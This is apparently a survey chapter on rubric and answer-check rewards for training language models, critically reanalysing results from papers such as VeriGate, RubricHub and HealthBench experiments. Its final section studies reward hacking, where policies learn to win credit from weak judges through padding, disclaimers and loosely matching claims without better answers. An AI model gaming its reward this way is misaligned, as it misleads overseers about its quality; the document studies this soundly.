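HERO also multiplies rewards by a factor that gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Accuracy rose with this factor from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on the 250-problem test. In the formula, the factor multiplies every reward in a group equally, so it would cancel in standard GRPO. Either the implementation applies it differently or these gains are noise.

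### Gating: VeriGate

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step, only when the answer check marks every rollout in a group wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, the policy gets no update from the reward. Groups with only wrong answers are common. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, all the sampled answers were wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

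When the gate opens, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} p_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps in that rollout. The mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ cover all steps of all rollouts in the group. The formula is meant to credit each step for the reasoning it makes possible.

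However, the sum favors earlier steps. If every rollout has three steps and every step scores 0.9, the sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. The advantages are then +1.22, 0 and −1.22, although all the steps are equally good. Rollouts with more steps also get larger sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and they argue that this removes one route to reward hacking. But raising every step's score by the same amount increases the sums for early steps more than for later ones, so the proof doesn't rule out a reward for longer solutions.

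The researchers trained on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The ablations show how much the gate matters:

| Reward for the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
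| Summed step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using the step scores did worse than the answer check. With the gate, even the cruder method, which multiplies all the step scores into a single reward, beat ordinary GRPO. The summed scores added only about one point over the gated product, so the gate's benefit is much clearer than theirs.

VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO with this model and 1.6 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give great weight to small changes on hard tests. For the larger model, solving one more problem on the 30-problem American Invitational Mathematics Examination counts as a 50% gain. About two thirds of the smaller model's total improvement came from one benchmark, AMC.

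In another ablation, Agrawal and colleagues mixed the two signals on every prompt by adding $\lambda V$ to the score of each step, with five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Giving the answer check more weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, especially on GSM8K and AMC. Summing the step scores may again be partly responsible. If the method adds $\lambda$ at each step before summing, a correct ten-step solution gets ten times the bonus of a correct one-step solution. The ablation is evidence against this form of mixing, but other forms might do better.

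The gate opens on the problems where the process reward model is least reliable. The reward model's scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on harder collections, though they still carried some useful information. Training only on 2,969 MATH problems that the language model had failed in every attempt gave an average accuracy of 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO.

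### Routing: a program for some criteria and a judge for the rest

Many tasks are only partly checkable by a program. For example, a question about a photograph of a clock might ask for the time and an explanation of how one can tell. A program can check the time, but the explanation needs a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore chose a scoring method for each rubric item individually.

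For a checkable item, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time, a number or the coordinates of an object. A program then compares this value with the target. The extractor does not receive the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. For the other items, a judge model compares the response with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model receives the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with that answer.

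The next step spreads out scores that lie close together. For each item, the rescaled score is

$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u-\ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The lower limit $\ell$ is 0.5 if every response reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. The upper limit $u$ is 1 if any response exceeds the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The final reward is

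$$R = m \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

The factor $m$ is normally 1. It becomes 0 if the response fails an essential item, only partly satisfies two or more essential items, or breaks a format rule, for example by repeating itself endlessly. Good marks on additional items therefore cannot make up for a wrong answer to the main question.

Rescaling before this test can make it very strict. Suppose three transcriptions of a document score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 on an essential item, all above the threshold. Their rescaled scores are 0.5, 0.81 and 1, so the second transcription counts as only partly satisfying the item. If the same happens on another essential item, that transcription's total reward is 0, although both raw scores were 0.95.

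Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three public datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 73.5%.

| Training data | Answer check | Routed rubric | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% | 0.8 |

The best result is 4.7 points above the starting model, but the answer check alone gained 3.9 points on the same data. The routed rubric scored higher in 31 of the 45 comparisons on individual benchmarks and lower in 12. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. The paper also offers an explanation for a smaller margin on OpenMMR, but its results show the largest margin on that benchmark.

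These runs changed the criteria, the rescaling and the essential-item rule together, so they do not isolate the effect of routing. The best evidence for routing comes from an audit of the scoring system that included 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. Removing the program hardly changed accuracy on normal responses, which was 95.0% with it and 95.3% without it. But removing it raised the share of unearned credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never stated a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool the scorer. Such errors matter more in training than in testing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward from weak judges kept rising after an independent panel's scores had leveled off.

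Checkable items still depend on a language model to extract the value that the program compares. The comparison is exact, but a response can cause the model to report a value that the response does not contain. On responses written to fool the scorer, the system gave unearned credit on 21.4% of checkable items and 13.7% of judged items.

### Training the judge on checkable tasks

Answer checks can also improve the judge. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models score a collection of responses and took the median score for each item. They then trained their judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for valid output and for extracted values and scores that matched the labels. Accuracy on individual items rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, but supervised fine-tuning alone reached 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added little. The labels came from other models, so the judge learned to agree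 with those models even where they were wrong.

Unit tests provide labels that do not depend on another model's judgment. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge of coding agents with reinforcement learning, using test results as labels for 91.3% of its training data. In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), the policy learns to solve problems and evaluate its own solutions at the same time, and the answer check supplies the reward for both. According to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 also assesses whether the rubric justifies the judge's criticisms.

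### Rubric items as hints during sampling

A rubric can also help produce better rollouts. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented a method called RGR-GRPO that uses it for both purposes. OpenAI's o3 writes a rubric for each question, with factual items about intermediate and final results and process items about the reasoning. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response meets every factual item} \\ \dfrac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

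A response with all the right results gets full marks even if it reached them by a different method than o3 expected. Qwen3-32B judges all the items, including the factual ones, so the reward has no programmatic check, although it is structured like a hybrid.

For each question, the policy first writes seven responses. If the best of them meets every item, the policy writes an eighth in the usual way. Otherwise it receives its best response and the list of items that this response failed, and writes an improved version. All eight responses then enter the GRPO update. For the improved one, the training objective uses

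$$f = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives a token when it sees only the question, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Training therefore teaches the policy to write the better response without the hints. The push on a token's log-probability is proportional to $\pi\gamma/(\pi+\gamma)^2$, which is greatest when $\pi$ equals $\gamma$. Tokens that the policy already expects, or almost never writes, have less influence.

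Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 questions from several subjects. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 44.6% to 52.3% with an answer check, 53.7% with the rubric reward and 55.8% with the rubric reward and the hints. Of the 3.5-point gain over the answer check, the rubric reward contributed 1.4 points and the hints 2.1. The rubric reward reached 53.5% with factual items alone, so process items added only 0.2 points. Giving hints on every question, instead of only when needed, reduced accuracy to 53.8%, barely above the run without hints.

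The answer check may have been a weak baseline because it was a program built for mathematics, while the questions also covered subjects such as chemistry and finance. Gupta and Joshi found that such programs often reject correct answers to science questions. The 1.4-point gain could come merely from the judge accepting more correct answers. The hints may also reveal solutions, because a failed factual item can contain the correct result. A policy given that result can generate plausible reasoning that leads to it, and correct results earn full reward whatever the reasoning.

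### Mixing by task: answer checks for closed questions, rubrics for open ones

The simplest design uses programmatic checks on some prompts and rubrics on others, without changing either reward. GRPO makes this easy because it compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so the two rewards need not share a scale. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training mixed rewards this way, though with reward models instead of rubrics.

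The survey of rubrics reports that such a mixture outperforms either reward alone. Its source is an experiment by a different team, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They assembled about a million science questions, 461,000 with answers that a program can check and 545,000 without, and had o3 write an average of 14.5 rubric items for each open question. The reward for an open question is

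$$R = \frac{w_{\text{ans}}\, j_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i j_i}{w_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $j_{\text{ans}}$ is a judge's verdict on the final answer and $j_i$ its verdict on rubric item $i$. The researchers state that rubric points cannot compensate for a wrong answer. But this is addition, so they can, unless $w_{\text{ans}}$ is larger than all the other weights combined. The paper describes it only as dominant.

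The experiment started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and GPQA-general contains the same questions without the options.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Answer checks, 100,000 closed questions | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Judge's single verdict, 100,000 open questions | 42.7% | 9.8% |
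| Ordinary rubric reward, 100,000 open questions | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric with answer item, 100,000 open questions | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Mixture, 100,000 closed and 53,000 open questions | 54.2% | 24.9% |

The separate item for the final answer clearly helped on open questions, adding 2.1 and 4.9 points over the ordinary rubric reward. The evidence for mixing rewards is weaker, because the mixture also used 53% more training questions. It beat the better of the two single rewards by 1.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 on GPQA-general, but a fair test would have kept the total at 100,000 training questions. The 1.8-point lead also amounts to fewer than four of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

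The paper's figures for GPQA-general are also inconsistent. In another experiment, what appears to be the same starting model (it has the same 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond) scored 24.6% on GPQA-general. Training it on closed questions with answer checks alone added 5.8 points, which would bring it to 30.4%, well above the 24.9% reported for the mixture.

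## Training on rubrics alone in medicine and science

For many questions in medicine and science, developers have no answer check and must train on a rubric alone. Later projects have followed the approach Gunjal and colleagues took in *Rubrics as Rewards* and reported much larger gains. The largest gains are on tests that a judge also marks with rubrics. On tests with an answer key, scores have risen in science, sometimes by a lot, but have hardly changed in medicine.

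### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both with access to the reference answers. Each rubric item had to make sense to a non-expert without further research, and was categorized as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

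One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis and a base deficit of 40 mEq per liter. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential items, the formula and the 150 mEq dose. Three important items cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has an optional item on what the base deficit means and a pitfall item on the risks of overcorrection.

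The weighted sum counts an essential item as 1.0, an important one as 0.7, an optional one as 0.3 and a pitfall as 0.9, and the weights here total 5.3. A response that recommends the full 780 mEq, a dose five times too high, could still earn points for the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the optional item. Its reward would be 2.7/5.3, or 0.51.

The pitfall could make this worse. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that meeting them is good, but a response meets this one by failing to mention the risks. If it entered training with that wording and a positive weight, the dangerous response would score 0.68.

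If the judge instead gives a single rating based on the whole rubric, it can let the wrong dose decide the rating, but developers can no longer see which criterion produced it. Using a single rating gave the best results overall.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained using GRPO for 300 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. The main baselines used Likert rewards, in which a judge rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The judge saw the reference answer in one baseline but not in the other. Training on the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as conciseness, did worse than training on prompt-specific rubrics.

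### Results on HealthBench and GPQA

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A model judge applies these criteria, and the score has the same form as a rubric reward with penalties for errors.

In the published version, the best rubric method beat the reference-free Likert reward by up to 31% on HealthBench (28% in the paper's first version) and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 24.0% to 31.4% would count as 31%. On GPQA-Diamond, a 7% improvement on a score of 35% is about 2.5 points, or five of the 198 questions. The paper's confidence intervals for GPQA-Diamond cover variation between ten evaluation runs, but not the uncertainty from the small number of questions.

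The size of the lead also depends on the judge. In a comparison of four judges on synthetic medical rubrics, the policy trained with rubrics led the Likert policy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by 0.8 and 0.1 with two larger Qwen models.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

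| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Likert reward, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Likert reward with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics beat the plain Likert reward by 12.0 points. Showing the Likert judge the reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, so the rubrics' advantage is 4.2 points when both methods use references. The paper describes even its weakest rubric variant as significantly better than the Likert reward with references, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. Another table in the paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same setup as the last row, which suggests that scores can vary by a point or more between runs.

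Surprisingly, the human-written rubrics trained a slightly worse policy than o3-mini's rubrics, even though they came from HealthBench itself and therefore closely resemble the criteria in the test. The details of a rubric's design also mattered little. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%.

### RubricHub

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection, with about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write candidate criteria for each prompt, given a sample response. After these are merged, a model reads two of the best responses and adds criteria that only an exceptional answer would meet. The medical rubrics average more than 30 items, compared with 7.5 in the earlier dataset.

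The collection serves for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the best one if it earned more than 60% of the points, which left 30,000 examples. They then ran reinforcement learning separately in each domain. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
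| None | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 44.4 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 58.5 |

In the two-stage run, fine-tuning raised the HealthBench score by 21.6 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by another 24.9. But reinforcement learning alone raised it by 43.4 points, so the policy could learn from the rubric reward most of what it learned from GPT-5.1's answers. Fine-tuning beforehand added only 3.1 points on HealthBench and almost nothing on GPQA-Diamond.

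The low starting score exaggerates the achievement. A base model has not learned to hold a conversation, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.1 on HealthBench. Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 46.7 with extended reasoning switched off, so about half of the rise only brought the model up to the level of an ordinary chat model.

The final HealthBench score of 69.3 is above GPT-5's 67.2, but GPT-5 scored 85.7 on GPQA-Diamond, 27 points more than the best RubricHub policy. The training evidently raises HealthBench scores much more than it narrows the general gap in ability. Some of the HealthBench gain may also not reflect better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used RubricHub's medical prompts in the experiment where HealthBench scores rose while scores on physicians' consensus criteria fell by half.

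The text of the rubrics made a large difference. Trained on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with rubrics rewritten by the RubricHub method. Most of the improvement probably came from having stronger models write the rubrics, because on RubricHub's own prompts, training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without any of the extra steps gave a score of 60.9. The full procedure raised this to 66.2. Adding penalties for errors lowered it to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria.

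### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric cannot cover everything the policy will produce. If a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide and the rubric's only item is that limewater turns milky, a response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores as well as one without it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* to argue for adding criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier or reference version. It describes differences that the rubric misses, turns them into new weighted criteria and removes duplicates.

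They support the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the complete set of true criteria would give, $g_R$ is the update from the existing rubric, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of a response, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. However, the derivation assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set and has the right weight, and o3-mini might add one that doesn't.

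Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,864 expert-written problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with an average of 18 human-written criteria each. Training raised the rubric score on similar held-out problems from 33.6 to 39.2 with the fixed rubrics and to 41.5 with the added criteria.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, change the reward differently, by introducing a fixed list of general criteria one at a time. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method needs no stronger teacher. It compares rollouts in pairs, and the reward of rollout $i$ when $k$ criteria are active is

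$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,\frac{\text{wins}_{i,m}}{G-1}$$

where $\text{wins}_{i,m}$ is how many of the other $G-1$ rollouts it beats on criterion $m$. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The comparisons are expensive. With eight rollouts and 13 criteria, the judge has to decide 364 pairs for every prompt.

The schedule comes from an experiment in creative writing. When a policy trained on a single criterion, it kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Motwani and colleagues therefore move to the next criterion before quality declines. Progress stopped within a few hundred steps with a static rubric but continued past 1,000 with the curriculum. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time.

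On HealthBench, the method improved Qwen3-4B's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a static rubric and 13.5% for HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics. In a separate experiment on the consensus criteria, which several physicians had validated, the method improved the score by 25.4%, the static rubric by 7.5% and the prompt-specific rubrics by 10.5%. A version of the method with ordinary scores instead of pairwise comparisons still produced improvements of 13.4% in the first experiment and 23.9% in the second, so most of the benefit came from the schedule.

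The 13 general criteria did at least as well as rubrics written for each prompt, which is surprising because generic criteria had done poorly in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But Motwani and colleagues built their 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the policy trained on a summary of the rubrics used to test it. They report no results on a medical test with an answer key.

### Scores on tests with an answer key

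Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training on rubrics improves performance on tasks the rubrics don't cover. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The judge also received the passage, so it could check facts that the policy had to supply from memory.

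Like Dash and colleagues, they argue that a judge's independent errors on separate criteria partly cancel out. When the criteria have unequal weights and each error has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The six positive items in the bicarbonate rubric originally had weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which gives $M_{\text{eff}}$ = 484/88 = 5.5. The variance is therefore less than a fifth that of a single score with the same error. Errors that affect several criteria together, such as a judge's tendency to favor confident prose, do not average out like this.

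After training, the policy scored 71.7% on held-out rubrics, up from 26.1%, according to the same judge model that had given the rewards. Its accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH and from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set of GPQA. The GSM8K gain is only 12 problems and could be noise. The GPQA gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but the starting score was about what guessing would give with four options per question, so the policy may only have learned to reason before choosing, or to state its choice clearly. This was a single training run, and the researchers did not test their fine-tuned baseline on these benchmarks.

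In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 5,166 prompts, nine tenths of them medical. Three models write criteria independently, and the final rubric keeps only those that all three support. A judge scores each criterion 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for an error. Two correct items and one error therefore average 1/3, the same as one correct item and two omissions. When all eight responses in a group receive the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs so that the group can still provide a training signal.

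Several of these projects report GPQA-Diamond, where scores can be set side by side:

| Source | Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, fixed rubrics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.7% | 36.2% |
| Rezaei and colleagues, added criteria | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.7% | 38.1% |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B | 41.1% | 44.7% |
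| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| Li and colleagues, no fine-tuning | Qwen3-14B-Base | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.0% | 59.4% |

Every policy improved. The smaller gains are weak evidence individually, since 3.4 points is only about seven questions, but chance is unlikely to have raised all seven scores. Training on such material is also not enough by itself to produce gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning on RubricHub's responses lowered GPQA-Diamond scores by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 12.0 for the larger. Rezaei and colleagues found no gain from a Likert reward on the same prompts as their rubrics (34.5%).

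In two studies, rubric training in medicine raised HealthBench scores much more than accuracy on medical examinations. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it raised the HealthBench scores of two models by 5.8 and 5.0 points but lowered their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, by 2.6 and 0.2 points. The gap was larger in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Their policy rose from 6.3 to 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, but gained only 1.6 points on the examination questions of MedMCQA and 1.1 on the medical subjects of MMLU. It lost 4.6 points on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts.

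One plausible explanation is that rubric training changes a policy's reasoning more than its factual knowledge. That would help on GPQA, where many questions require several steps, but do little on an exam that mainly tests recall. The 17-point gain by Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation, because they trained almost entirely on medical data and tested on physics, chemistry and biology questions. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts can similarly improve performance in mathematics. The choice of prompts may also have helped in the other Qwen3 experiments, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and RubricHub both reused science questions that Gunjal and colleagues had selected to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects.

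Rubric training can also damage skills that a program can check, such as instruction following. On IFEval, the policy trained by Zhu and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 74.7%, and versions without the pairwise comparisons fell to about 45%, even though 5% of the training prompts were instruction-following tasks.

### The missing answer-check arm

None of the projects in the GPQA table trained a second copy of the policy with an answer check on the same prompts, so their results don't show what share of the RLVR gain rubric training recovered. Published RLVR results can't replace this comparison because they come from other models and prompts. HealthBench can't replace it either, because it grades responses with rubrics, which favors a policy trained on rubrics over one trained with answer checks.

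The missing comparison would be easy to run on some of the data. The bicarbonate question has a numerical answer, so a program or a judge with the key could check the dose alone, but the dose was made one item in the rubric. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* also suggest an essential item for stating the final answer, with a multiple-choice letter as the example. Training on rubrics alone therefore often includes an answer check by a judge, and it may teach the policy the answer format of a test such as GPQA.

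Bi and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison, using the same questions for both rewards. Without hints, their rubric reward had a recovered share of about 1.2. But the rubrics contained the correct results, and the answer check was probably a weak baseline outside mathematics.

The experiment that mixed closed and open science questions supports the opposite conclusion. Training with ordinary rubrics improved GPQA-Diamond scores by only about a quarter as much as training with answer checks. When the rubrics included a separate, heavily weighted item for the final answer, the gain was about two thirds as large as with answer checks. The questions differed between the arms, so these figures don't give the true share of the answer-check gain that rubrics recover either. But they suggest that much of the gain from rubric training on checkable science tests comes from the part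 of the rubric that checks the answer.

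## How models exploit rubric rewards

Rubric training raised HealthBench scores much more than medical examination scores, so policies may be learning to collect rubric points without giving better answers. This can happen because the judge credits criteria that a response does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important, in which case even a perfect judge would reward a worse response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

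### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses on the same rubrics. On responses from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak judge's errors were false acceptances, which made up 10.3% of its medical verdicts.

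A rising reward can reflect better responses, more judge errors or both. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 new prompts every 25 steps and looked only at criteria for which it had just begun to get credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous test, $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ is its weight.

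Suppose the judge has newly credited three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. Only the first criterion counts as exploited, because the panel must be unanimous, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because it excludes criteria that only some of the panel reject, such as the second.

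| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate for the weak medical judge started at 39% because the untrained policy met few criteria, even though the judge wrongly credited a criterion in only about 10% of its verdicts. If the policy met a quarter of the criteria, a judge with these error rates would credit about 28.5% of all criteria, and more than a third of those credits would be wrong.

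The rate may have risen without the judge making more errors. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because there are fewer real improvements. Either way, the panel rejected most of the credit that the policy newly earned late in training. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

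HealthBench shows how much this mattered on a separate test. GPT-4.1, which was not on the panel, graded responses to 1,000 conversations:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak judge lost 1.5 points after its peak, about a fifth of what it had gained. (The paper's text says a quarter, but its table does not support that.) It still finished 6.3 points above its starting score, so on this test exploitation removed only part of the benefit of training.

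### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- *partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things, such as two separate facts or at least three examples, and the judge accepts a response that gives only some of them;
- *missing content* (34.6%): the judge infers a claim or an explanation that the response never gives;
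- *loose matching* (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Better judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. *MetaRubric* (2026) points out that with GRPO, a response that gets credit for a generic statement can receive as large an advantage as one that includes the required action.

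### When the rubric leaves something out

To study the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it compared the responses without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Its average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

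| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the presence criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, perhaps for the same reason that a single rubric score encouraged self-correction looping in mathematics.

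Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong, so this imbalance is probably common. But the evidence that it caused the decline is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (r = 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no relation to length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Adding penalties may not be a simple fix, since it lowered the HealthBench score in the RubricHub experiments.

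The instructions for the rubric-free comparison also contributed to the result. They told the judges to rate conciseness and to place a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A response with three times as many claims would therefore get a lower rating even if the same share of them were wrong. This may explain much of the result, because responses that met more presence criteria tended to have more incorrect claims (r = 0.20) but not a higher share of incorrect claims (r = −0.01). More false statements can still do more harm, but they don't show that the policy's claims became less accurate on average.

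The reversal was milder on HealthBench prompts. Of the 718 prompts with a clear winner in both comparisons, the panel without rubrics preferred the original model on 57%. The average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

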